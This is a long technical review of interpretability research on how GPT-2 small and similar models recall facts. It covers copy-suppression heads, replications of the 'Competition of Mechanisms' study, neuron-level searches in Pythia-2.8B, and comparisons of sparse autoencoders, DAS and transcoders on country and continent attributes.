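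The effect didn't carry over to CounterFact, a collection of statements about many kinds of facts, built by Meng and colleagues for their editing experiments. There, the same settings reduced both remembered and contextual answers and produced more invalid ones. Yu and colleagues looked for such heads only in their larger models, including GPT-2 XL, which left open whether GPT-2 small has them.

### "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google"

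Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied this question in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They built 10,000 prompts for each model from CounterFact. Each prompt states something false and then repeats the sentence up to the last word, for example "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can complete the sentence by copying "Google" or recalling "Apple".

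In GPT-2 small, the false answer was more probable than the true one on 96% of the prompts. The false answer is arguably the appropriate one, given the word "Redefine" in the prompt. The true answer did better when the two answers were similar in meaning. It also did better in larger models, and in Pythia-6.9B it was the more probable answer about 30% of the time.

Ortu and colleagues used direct logit attribution at the last position to calculate how much more each component adds to the false answer than to the true one. Attention contributed more to this difference than the MLP layers, and layers 0 to 4 contributed almost nothing. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10, all name movers or backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit, were among the heads that favoured the false answer most. L10H7 and L11H10 together supplied about 70% of the network's total contribution against the false answer.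 The competition in this task is therefore largely between heads that Wang and colleagues had already described as copying or anti-copying.

Two interventions support this. When Ortu and colleagues removed L10H7 and L11H10, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the two heads' attention from the last token to the false word by five, which changed only two of the 33,264 attention weights on the prompt, the share rose to about half. They described this increase as a large improvement in the model's factual recall.

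### Why this is indirect evidence about recall

Both heads attend mainly to "Google", not to "iPhone". On average, L10H7 lowers the logit of the false word by 1.13 and L11H10 lowers it by 1.05, more than any other heads in the model. As Ortu and colleagues report, neither head raises the logit of the true answer, and they conclude that the heads help the true answer by penalising the false one.

If the two heads' effect comes entirely from attending to the false word, multiplying that attention by five lowers the word's logit by roughly another 8.7 (four times 2.18), ignoring normalisation and later layers. Whichever word ranked second then becomes the top prediction. The invented logits below illustrate this for two prompts with the same false answer.

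| Word | First prompt, before | First prompt, after | Second prompt, before | Second prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15.0 | 6.3 | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Apple | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| the | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The intervention is the same in both cases, but only the first prompt produces a true answer, because other components had already ranked "Apple" above "the". The intervention's success rate therefore depends on how often the true answer is already ranked next. The experiment does not show how the model arrives at that ranking.

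Ortu and colleagues offer one piece of direct evidence about the source. At the subject's position, the first MLP layer raises the true answer's logit from 0.38 to 0.74 in the first sentence and from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second, which resembles the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. The effect is small, since the true answer's logit grows to around 15 at the last position, although part of that growth may be common to many words. These figures are also averages over prompts about very different subjects, which turned out to matter.

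### Prompts that contain their own answer

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments in 2025. They share a co-author and both built on the original code, so they are not fully independent of each other. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of the original results. As a control, they strengthened random heads in the same layers, using multipliers up to ten. The model still mostly gave the false answer, so the effect does depend on L10H7 and L11H10.

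Campregher and colleagues also noticed that many subjects contain the true answer. A model asked who makes "Microsoft Office 2007" can copy "Microsoft" from the subject without having stored anything about the product. They counted a prompt as hinted if the subject's name contains the true answer. Of GPT-2 small's 10,000 prompts, 6,229 were hinted. Pythia-6.9B had only 2,855 hinted prompts, presumably because it can answer more questions without such help.

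They then multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by ten, which gave slightly more true answers in GPT-2 small than the original factor of five.

| GPT-2 small's answer | Hinted prompts | Unhinted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| True | 71% | 23% |
| False | not stated | about 32% |
| Neither | not stated | 45% |

Multiplying the percentages by the numbers of prompts gives about 4,400 true answers on hinted prompts and 900 on unhinted ones, so roughly five out of six true answers came from prompts that already contained them. Without a hint, suppressing the false word most often led to a word that was neither the false one nor the true answer, as in the second prompt of the invented example.

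The 23% could also be too high or too low as an estimate of recall. It could be too high because the model may still be able to guess the answers to some unhinted prompts, and too low because GPT-2 small does not know all the answers. The other replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), checked the claim that the model completes every sentence correctly when no false statement precedes it. GPT-2 small completed only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts correctly, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. Neither group reports how many of the 3,771 unhinted prompts GPT-2 small could answer on its own.

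Dotsinski and colleagues found the same problem when they sorted the prompts by topic with an automatic classifier. More than half fell under "Autos and Vehicles" or "Computers and Electronics". Nearly all of those prompts are about which company makes a product, and most of the product names begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Nintendo DS Lite". Strengthening the two heads made the true answer win more often than the false one in these two categories and in "Internet and Telecom". In every other category, the false answer still won more often.

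Differences between topics also cast doubt on the evidence for enrichment at the subject. The true answer had a raised logit at the subject's position in "Autos and Vehicles", as in the original study, but not in "Arts and Entertainment", which covers facts such as a celebrity's citizenship. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that the signal at the subject is spurious and comes from subjects that contain the answer, since a vector at the token "Honda" will naturally raise the logit for "Honda".

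The comparison doesn't isolate the first MLP layer, so it doesn't show whether that layer adds anything on prompts without a hint. The logit lens may also have missed an answer that was there. But the rise from 0.9 to 1.93 can't count as a measurement of recall until someone repeats the measurement using only prompts without a hint.

### The heads also suppress true statements

If L10H7 and L11H10 helped the model to prefer facts, they should not suppress a correct answer that appears in the prompt. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false word with the true one, giving "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and strengthening the two heads' attention to "Apple" as before.

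The share of true answers fell steadily. In GPT-2 small, it was below 90% at a factor of five and below 70% at a factor of ten. With the three corresponding heads in Pythia-6.9B, it also fell below 70% at a factor of ten, and the model mostly output "the" or "also" instead. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

The true answer survived more often here than false answers did in the original experiment, but that isn't good evidence that the heads suppress true statements less. Copying and the model's learned associations with the iPhone both support "Apple", while "Google" depends mainly on copying. Heads that lowered both words equally would therefore still displace "Google" more often. Comparing how much the heads lower each word at normal strength would settle the question more directly than counting answers.

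The original study and the replication differ less on the mechanism than their conclusions suggest. Ortu and colleagues had already said that the heads suppress the false word, and cited McDougall and colleagues' account. The replication corrects the inference that more true answers mean stronger factual recall. On these prompts, suppressing a copied word and recalling a fact produce the same output whenever the copied word is false and the true word already ranks second.

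### How far the effect depends on the wording

The original prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, which strongly encourages copying. Campregher and colleagues reworded one or both sentences. Their "Consider" version reads "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", and another version begins "Many people know iPhone". The table gives GPT-2 small's share of true answers for some combinations of wordings, at three strengths of the two heads' attention to the false word.

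| First sentence | Second sentence | Normal strength | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% |
| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 0.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% |
| "Consider" | original | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |
| original | "Many people know" | 7.5% | 60.7% | 34.7% |

The false answer is harder to override when the two sentences match. If they differ, the model copies less even before any intervention, and a factor of five works better than a factor of ten. Changing only the first sentence to the "Consider" version raised true answers from 4.1% to 21.9% with no intervention in the model, so repetition accounts for a good part of the 96% in the original experiment.

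Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They first built a cleaner set of prompts, keeping only those where GPT-2 small gives the true answer when the false statement is absent, and either the true or the false answer when it is present. On the 6,098 prompts in the original format, the true answer beat the false one 4.98% of the time, rising to 46.15% when they multiplied the heads' attention by five. They call this ablation, although it strengthens the heads. On 4,329 prompts in the question format, the true answer beat the false one 49.8% of the time without any intervention.

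Strengthening the heads on those questions again removed many more false answers than it added true ones. False answers fell from 2,171 to 175, while true answers rose from 2,158 to 2,751. On about 1,400 prompts, the model now gave a word that was neither the true nor the false answer. Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% true answers, but that percentage excludes those prompts. The figure for all prompts is 64%.

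The word before the false statement had a smaller effect. With "Review" in place of "Redefine", 1.9% of the answers were true, and with "Assess", 6.4% were. Strengthening the heads increased these shares to 31% and 49%.

The main patterns in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B held up in both replications. Attention affects which of the two answers wins more than the MLP layers do, a few late heads have most of the influence, and those that help the true answer do so by suppressing the false one. The strength of the effect generalises much less well. Dotsinski and colleagues tried a second collection of facts, MQuAKE, but GPT-2 small could answer only about 500 of its 8,346 questions, and filtering left 228. Strengthening the heads had a weaker effect on most topics in this set, though many topics had very few questions. In Llama 3.1 8B they found only one head with a large effect, and it favoured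 the false answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

Campregher and colleagues also found that the size of each head's contribution depends on the type of answer. In GPT-2 small, each of the main heads still favours the same answer, true or false, whether the answer is, for example, a place or an organisation. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads switch. L24H5 favours the false answer when the answer is a location and the true one when it is a language. Averaging over all topics would almost completely hide such a head's effect.

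### The same heads when nothing in the prompt is false

Copy suppression also explains what L10H7 and L11H10 do on plain capital prompts. After "The capital of France is", the model is about to repeat "France", because L9H8 and L10H0 have just brought that word to the last position. When Lv and colleagues blocked the two negative heads, the capital's probability barely rose. The country's name became more probable in layer 10, but its probability still dropped steeply in layer 11.

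So the two heads mainly lower "France" here, just as they lower "Google" after the false statement about the iPhone. Their negative scores in the patching experiment, which measured the logit of the capital, may be a side effect, because a vector that points away from "France" will also point somewhat away from "Paris" if the two words have similar unembedding vectors. Lv and colleagues did not test this explanation.

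The comparison also shows why a head's label should not be based on one dataset. L10H7 looks like a head that opposes the right answer on the indirect-object task, but appears to support the truth on the "Redefine" prompts. On capital prompts, it seems to help suppress the country after the model has used it. McDougall and colleagues' more general description of the head as suppressing copying covers all three cases.

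### Where the true answer comes from

On hinted prompts, the true answer most likely comes from the subject itself. GPT-2 small has several heads that copy names, and the prompt states the subject, "Microsoft Office 2007", twice, so they have two chances to copy "Microsoft". Copying would then explain both the false answer and the true one, with L10H7 and L11H10 shifting the balance towards the true one. This is a guess, because neither replication traced which heads read the company's name from the subject.

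That explanation doesn't work for the unhinted prompts. Something must raise "Apple" above the other words after "iPhone was developed by", but the analysis by Ortu and colleagues was poorly suited to finding it. They ranked heads by their effect on the difference between the two answers. When the false answer is already in the prompt, heads that copy or suppress it dominate such a ranking, and all the heads with large effects in their results attend to the false word. A head that raised "Apple" by 0.3 would barely show up next to them, and one that raised all technology companies equally would not show up at all.

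Research on the MLP layers is no more complete. They contribute less than attention to the competition between the true and false answers at the last position, but that competition is mostly about copying, which attention heads do. Because the measurement captures only direct effects, it could miss an MLP layer that supplies the fact at the subject position. No study has identified the components that supplied the true answer on the roughly 900 unhinted prompts where GPT-2 small gave it once the false answer was removed.

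## The search for the stored fact in neurons and learned features (2023 to 2026)

When GPT-2 small answers "Apple" without a hint in the prompt, something in its weights must link the iPhone to Apple. Accounts of larger models suggest looking at the subject's position, where MLP layers add stored information about the subject before attention retrieves it. The most thorough search for the lookup at that position examined individual neurons in Pythia-2.8B. In GPT-2 small, researchers have instead looked for directions in the running total that represent one property of a subject, such as the country a city is in.

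### Why a fact may have no neuron of its own

A very simple memory, built from keys and values like those in ROME, shows how superposition hides facts. For each subject $i$, take a key $k_i$ (an activation pattern of length 1) and a value $v_i$ (a vector for its attribute), and add up one small matrix per fact:

$$W = \sum_i v_i\, k_i^{T}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the key for France gives

$$W k_{France} = v_{France} + \sum_{i \neq France} (k_i \cdot k_{France})\, v_i$$

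The first term is the stored attribute, and the rest is interference from other facts. Suppose that France's key has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 20 other keys, and that all values are perpendicular and have length 1. The interference then has a length of about 0.22, so the right attribute still stands out.

Each neuron's output weights mix the values of every fact whose key uses that neuron. France's key can still retrieve the attribute, but the attribute can't be read by inspecting the neurons one at a time.

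Facts can share neurons in this way without much harm because the model never has to retrieve Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token.

### From an athlete's name to a sport in Pythia-2.8B

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer such a memory neuron by neuron. They chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave Tiger Woods and golf as a worked example, then asked for one athlete's sport. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do this well for many athletes.

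The researchers kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They acknowledge that this includes some lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among three sports would be right for about 333 of 1,000 unknown athletes, though the 50% threshold excludes the less confident guesses.

Names made a good test because a single token usually doesn't identify a person. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so the model has to combine them before it can look up Michael Jordan's sport. The team reduced this process to three steps.

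1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token. For two-token names, the result is close to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.
2. The MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the sum into a vector that represents the athlete, including the sport.
3. Later attention heads, above all L16H20, read the sport from that vector and carry it to the end of the prompt.

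The evidence for the last step is strong. The team multiplied L16H20's OV matrix by the unembedding vectors of the three sports to get a linear readout. This readout, applied at the last token of the name, identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes.

The readout was still right about 90% of the time when applied after layer 6 instead of layer 16. The researchers then removed the text before the name and replaced the output of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with averages. Accuracy was then 85% after layer 6 and reached 94% when they included more MLP layers. The model therefore retrieves the sport mainly through early MLP layers, and does so whether or not the prompt is about sport.

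This is a form of subject enrichment simple enough to study closely. Five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons take the sum of two vectors as input and output a sport.

### Do single neurons recognise whole names?

The Google DeepMind team tested two ideas about what these layers do. The simpler one, single-step detokenization, is that each neuron responds to several complete names and directly adds all the model's stored facts about those people. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan might respond to "Michael" or "Tim" followed by "Jordan" or "Duncan", so it would also respond to Tim Jordan by mistake. Each athlete would activate a different set of neurons, however, so the errors would largely cancel out.

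If this were right, the five layers could work in parallel, because every neuron would read the name directly. The researchers cut the connections between pairs of MLP layers by replacing what one layer passed to another with an average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. Later layers must therefore use something earlier layers produce, though it could be as simple as a stronger copy of the surname.

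The idea also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team tested this on nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded the effect on each fact. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

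A third test measured whether the neurons that feed L16H20 do the combining themselves. For a neuron with average activation $E$, the non-linear excess for Michael Jordan is

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{neither name})$$

If each name adds 1 to the activation, the result is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the neuron responds only to the full name, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The team measured the excess before and after each neuron's activation function to distinguish neurons that combine the names from neurons that pass on an earlier combination. For the median athlete, the neurons that write directly to L16H20 did only about 23% of the combining, and most of it happened earlier.

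The researchers are wary of this measure because it takes differences of differences and required many choices about which neurons to count. The single-neuron replacements also have a weakness, because other neurons may compensate. But three quite different tests give evidence against the idea, at least in its strict form.

### Do early layers scramble the name first?

The team's other idea, hash and lookup, is that early MLP layers turn each name into a vector almost perpendicular to those of all other names, and that later layers map these vectors to facts.

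A short argument shows why scrambling would help. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and that "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan" contribute $m$, $t$, $j$ and $d$ to the input. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then $m + j > \theta$ and $t + d > \theta$, so

$$(m + d) + (t + j) > 2\theta$$

If the neuron's input is a plain sum of the two names, at least one of the two sums in brackets must exceed $\theta$, so the neuron also fires for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Once earlier layers have given each full name its own direction, the neuron can respond only to the two basketball players.

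Two results suggest that the early layers do more than scramble names. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the sport, using 80% of the names, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was already about 50% on the summed name vectors, compared with 33% for chance, and rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Under pure scrambling, the sport should be unreadable in the early layers and then appear suddenly. Known names also produced longer MLP output vectors than invented combinations of the same first names and surnames, whereas pure scrambling would treat both alike.

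The team found some support for a weaker version. If an MLP layer preserves the additive structure of names, then its output for Michael Jordan plus its output for Tim Duncan should equal its output for Michael Duncan plus its output for Tim Jordan. The team measured the gap between the two sums and divided it by the gap for unrelated names, so that 0 means the structure is intact and 1 means it is gone. Most of the five layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have made the layers disrupt the additive structure more than an arbitrary layer would.

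This is compatible with scrambling followed by lookup, and with many other processes. The researchers concede that the weaker version, in which the layers scramble names but also add some information about the sport, is extremely hard to disprove.

They did find one readable neuron. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 responds more strongly to a randomly chosen baseball player than to a randomly chosen other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But outside the athlete prompts, it responded to the word "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". Because the neuron represents a large category, finding it doesn't explain how the model links a particular person to baseball.

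After six or seven person-months on the whole project, the team judged that it had mostly failed to explain how the five layers work. It had found where the lookup happens and what it outputs, and had ruled out the strict versions of two explanations, but had not found another to replace them.

### Must a memorised fact be unexplainable?

In a later part of the series, the Google DeepMind team argues that the nature of the task may explain the failure. Explanations of neural networks usually break the computation into steps with meaningful intermediate results. For example, a network that classifies photographs may detect edges first and then shapes, because edges help it recognise many different objects.

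The researchers call such widely shared properties macrofeatures, and properties specific to one example, such as "is Michael Jordan", microfeatures. They argue that no macrofeature helps in pure memorisation. For example, knowing which team LeBron James plays for barely helps to predict Donovan Mitchell's team. Intermediate results can then only be arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete, with no shorter description of what it represents. The only complete explanation would be the full table of athletes and their sports.

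The argument depends on the facts being unrelated, but the team admits that many facts are related. English plurals mostly follow a rule, with exceptions such as "children" that a speaker has to memorise. Two facts about the same subject can also be correlated, so a network can store them more efficiently together. Even the sports task has such regularities, as the 50% accuracy on the summed names shows. The researchers expect that an investigator studying a network that combines rules with exceptions could find the rules but not a simple account of the exceptions.

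Geography has many such regularities. A city's country determines its continent, apart from a few countries that span two. Some capitals contain the country's name, as Mexico City does. France's language, neighbours and capital occur in the same texts. GPT-2 small may therefore store geographical facts in a more structured way than Pythia-2.8B stores athletes. In the athlete experiments, the model must also combine a first name and a surname, whereas "France" is a single token.

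The length of the table is not a serious obstacle either. Once the 1,500 names are listed, recording one of three sports for each takes at most $1{,}500 \times \log_2 3$, or about 2,400 bits. But the five MLP layers contain about 260 million weights, which are also used for many other things, and nobody knows how to separate the part that stores the sports.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) at Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory built MLPs to store a chosen list of facts, rather than dissecting trained networks. According to Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025), the construction matches the theoretical limit for some embeddings, storing $F$ facts in a number of bits proportional to $F \log F$. This is what a plain table needs if each subject can have any of about $F$ answers, since identifying one of them takes $\log_2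 F$ bits. A transformer can learn to use these MLPs for factual recall.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, then proposed a simpler construction that calculates the weights with a formula instead of training them by gradient descent. A Hebbian memory strengthens the links between patterns that belong together. Its most basic form is the sum of small matrices in the France example.

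These constructions weaken the pessimistic conclusion without refuting the argument behind it. The list of facts may be impossible to shorten, but a reader who has the list and a formula can still understand how the weights store the facts. The DeepMind team had allowed for this possibility when it suggested looking for structure in how a lookup is organised, even if the lookup's intermediate results mean nothing. It is not known whether GPT-2 small's training produced anything like these constructions. A formula that turns facts into weights also doesn't give investigators a way to recover the facts from the weights.

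Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* sorts directions in weight space by curvature, meaning how sharply the average loss rises when the weights change along them. The loss rises sharply along directions that many examples share and changes little along a direction used for one memorised example. Sorting can therefore separate memorised content from shared computation and let an editor suppress the memorised content, but it does not identify which direction holds which fact.

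The DeepMind team advised treating the early MLP layers as a closed box and studying what the resulting vectors represent and how later layers use them.

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used this method to test whether parts of the vector at a city's name separately control what the model says about the city's country and its continent. If so, an experimenter should be able to make the model place Toronto in Japan while still placing it in North America.

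GPT-2 small needed examples to answer these questions, so each prompt began with five. The country prompt listed Toronto, Beijing, Miami, Santiago and London with their countries, and ended with a new city followed by "is a city in the country of". The continent prompt had the same form. Chaudhary and Geiger kept the 40 cities that had single-token names and for which the model gave both answers correctly.

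Each test used a base city and a source city. With Toronto as the base and Tokyo as the source, the experimenter ran both prompts and replaced part of Toronto's vector with the corresponding part of Tokyo's. If that part controls the country, the country prompt should now give "Japan" and the continent prompt should still give "North America". For parts meant to control the continent, the expected answers are "Canada" and "Asia". The disentangle score is the average of the two accuracies:

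$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{country accuracy} + \text{continent accuracy})$$

Methods differ in how they divide the vector into parts. The simplest swaps some of the vector's 768 coordinates. Chaudhary and Geiger call these coordinates neurons, but they are entries of the running total, not the MLP neurons that the DeepMind team examined.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) first rotates the vector so that it can swap directions that mix many coordinates. Suppose a vector has two coordinates $(x, y)$, the model reads the country from $x + y$ and the continent from $x - y$, and Toronto's vector is (3, 1) while Tokyo's is (5, 5). Replacing only Toronto's $x$ with Tokyo's gives (5, 1), which has neither Tokyo's sum of 10 nor Toronto's difference of 2. DAS can find the two diagonal directions and swap only the sum, which gives (6, 4), with Tokyo's country and Toronto's continent.

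In the full model, DAS learns a rotation $R$ and a mask $m$, whose entries are pushed towards 0 (keep) or 1 (swap) during training. The new vector is

$$h' = R^{T}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{base} + m \odot R\,h_{source}\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Training adjusts $R$ and $m$ until the model gives the intended answers, so DAS needs examples labelled with the right country and continent.

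A sparse autoencoder learns its features from ordinary text, without such labels. For a vector $x$, it computes the features $f$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ as follows:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b_x)+b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Researchers hope that each feature will have one recognisable meaning, separating superposed concepts. Chaudhary and Geiger tested four existing SAEs for GPT-2 small: one from OpenAI, one from Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo. For the SAEs and the plain coordinates, they trained only the mask that selects which features or coordinates to swap.

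| Method | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Coordinates ("neurons") | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 39 and 40 |

OpenAI's SAE scores slightly higher than the coordinates at layer 1 and slightly lower at layer 5. The test set has 320 city pairs for each kind of change, so the standard error is at least 1.5 points even if the pairs are independent. These differences therefore mean little, and Chaudhary and Geiger reasonably conclude that the best SAE only matches the coordinates.

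### A score near 70 can mean no separation

The averages overstate how well the coordinates and OpenAI's SAE perform. At layer 1, the mask meant to change the continent swapped only 12% of the coordinates. The country stayed correct in 97% of cases, but the continent changed as intended in only 48%. The mask meant to change the country swapped 89% of the coordinates. The country changed as intended in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed correct in only 46%.

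So the masks swapped either very little or nearly everything. An experimenter could get a similar score without separating country from continent. Leaving Toronto's vector unchanged always preserves the country, and also gives the intended continent whenever both cities are on the same one. If 44% of the pairs share a continent, this scores (100 + 44) / 2 = 72. The published tables do not give the true share, but it could well be that high, because single-token cities in an English vocabulary probably cluster in North America and Europe. Chaudhary and Geiger plot a baseline without any intervention but do not discuss it.

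OpenAI's SAE shows the same pattern at layer 1, with country accuracies of 95% and 97% and continent accuracies of 51% and 49%. All four DAS accuracies at that layer, however, are between 93% and 99%, so DAS found directions that change one answer and mostly leave the other unchanged.

Some of the SAEs' poor results arise because they rebuild the city's vector inaccurately. Replacing the original vector with the rebuilt one, without swapping any features, reduced accuracy at layer 1 to about 95% for OpenAI's SAE and to about half for Bloom's. With one of the Apollo SAEs, accuracy fell to 1% on countries and 0% on continents, yet the same SAE scored 86% on countries when Chaudhary and Geiger swapped its features. They do not explain how a vector that has lost the city's country can still transfer another country. The result may reflect a difference between the two procedures, so it is weak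 evidence about that SAE.

The comparison favors DAS by design, because DAS was trained on the task being tested. Chaudhary and Geiger treat it as an upper limit. An SAE that falls short of DAS could still be useful, because DAS requires investigators to know what they are looking for. Failing to beat arbitrary coordinates is a more serious problem, because SAEs are meant to provide better units than those.

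### Why the DAS score falls after layer 7

DAS scores about 95 in the first seven layers and then declines. Chaudhary and Geiger attribute the decline to the model moving the knowledge away from the city's token. Once attention heads have carried the information to the end of the prompt, an intervention at the city's token doesn't affect the answer, because later heads no longer read from that position.

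This timing roughly agrees with the patching results on capitals. When Lv and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, the country became visible at the last position in layer 8. The two studies used different questions and subjects, but both suggest that GPT-2 small uses the subject's position mainly in the first two thirds of the network.

After the information about the country "moves," the city's vector may still contain it in layer 11, even though nothing reads it there. The city's position matters little by then. Bloom's SAE rebuilds the vector after layer 11 with an error more than a thousand times as large as at layer 1, yet the model answers every question correctly because no head remains to read the damaged vector.

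### Control over a fact is not an account of its storage

The DAS result is the best evidence so far that parts of GPT-2 small's vector at the subject token control individual attributes, but it provides much less evidence about how those attributes got into the vector.

A successful swap cannot show that the model has finished looking up facts about Toronto by the end of layer 1. If the vector only identified the city at that point, replacing all of it with Tokyo's would still change the answer to "Japan", because later layers would look up Tokyo instead. DAS could change the country and keep the continent, which makes it less likely that the vector only identifies the city. However, token embeddings already reflect which words occur in similar texts. The separation between country and continent could come from the embeddings, the first two layers or the way later layers read the vector.

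It looks less likely that the model works out the continent from the country at the end of the prompt. If it did, placing Toronto in Japan should also have moved it to Asia. The continent usually stayed the same, so the model seems to have another source for it. That source could be a stored fact about Toronto or whatever remains of Toronto's identity in the part that DAS did not swap.

The test also used few cities for a method that can adjust so many dimensions. The 40 cities give 1,600 ordered pairs, and Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs, not the cities, between training and testing, so the same cities could appear in both. The vectors of 40 cities in one prompt differ in at most 39 independent directions, but DAS swapped about 160 dimensions at layer 1 to change the continent, and more than 580 to change the country. DAS might have found directions that fit these 40 cities and would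 fail on a new one. Testing on cities left out of training would check this.

DAS carries a further risk because it uses gradient descent to search for directions that have the desired effect. The Google DeepMind team notes that swapping part of a vector can activate a pathway the model does not normally use, especially when that part was found by such a search. As with ROME's edits, success shows that the chosen directions can control the answer, but not that they usually do.

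The worked examples also make the task easier than recall from a question alone. The continent prompt already contains the answers for cities in Asia, Europe and the Americas, so the model only has to choose among them. It still needs a link between the city and its continent, but the examples may raise the probability of all the likely answers at once. The filter kept only cities that the model gets right, so the results describe its best cases.

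DAS thus shows where the information is and gives some evidence of its role. Explaining the mechanism would require showing which weights turn the token "Toronto" into the direction for Canada. Neither DAS nor an SAE trained on the running total can show this alone, because both describe a vector after the layers have produced it.

### Transcoders and the missing link between features

A transcoder suits the question better than an SAE because it imitates an MLP layer instead of rebuilding the vector it receives. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output, again with few active features, so its weights can show which features in the input lead to which additions to the running total. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones, which can combine a gradual build-up over several MLP layers into a single step.

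Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) published *circuit-tracer*, software that builds a graph of such features for a single prompt. It holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, which makes the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate exactly. The graph includes error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

In one example, they gave Gemma-2 2B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". To test these features, the researchers multiplied them by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

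This is good evidence that the model represents the state before it produces the capital. Part of the storage question remains open because the graph can connect a Texas feature to "Austin" only through a transcoder trained to imitate the model, and the original MLP may compute the same output differently. Strong interventions of this kind also have the same weakness as DAS.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied CLTs to GPT-2 small. The researchers trained the CLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers. They then studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number greater than 11. They chose this task because earlier work had traced it largely to MLP neurons.

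They found features that favour larger years, as expected, but also one that favours even numbers after odd ones and another that activates only when the input year is 11. Goodfire compares such narrow features to special-case lookups. The earlier study found neurons that apply the comparison more generally, so the CLT may have divided a general rule into separate cases.

If a CLT on capital prompts had one feature for "France to Paris" and another for "Italy to Rome", the features might reflect how GPT-2 small stores capitals, or only how the CLT represents them. Comparing features with the original neurons helped Goodfire notice this difference on the greater-than task, but no equally detailed account of neurons exists for capitals.

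A CLT of this size is also much larger than the model it explains, as one would expect if the model stores many separate things in the same weights. It has about 3.4 billion weights, 27 times as many as GPT-2 small has in total, counting one set of input weights per feature and one set of output weights for each layer the feature can write to. The explanation of one prompt can still be short, because only 79 features are active on average.

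Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59% for its best CLT. If this means that the model predicts the same top token 59% of the time when the CLT replaces its MLP layers, the replacement changes the top prediction in the other 41% of cases. The error could be worse for facts, because GPT-2 small often assigns the right capital a low probability and many facts would be rare in the CLT's 100 million tokens of training text.

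Attention would also need separate treatment because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, graphs with fixed attention patterns often leave out the features that determine where heads attend. If L9H8's own weights map some countries to their capitals, such a graph should show a direct connection from a feature for the country to the capital, with no MLP feature in between, but it would not explain why the head attends to the country.

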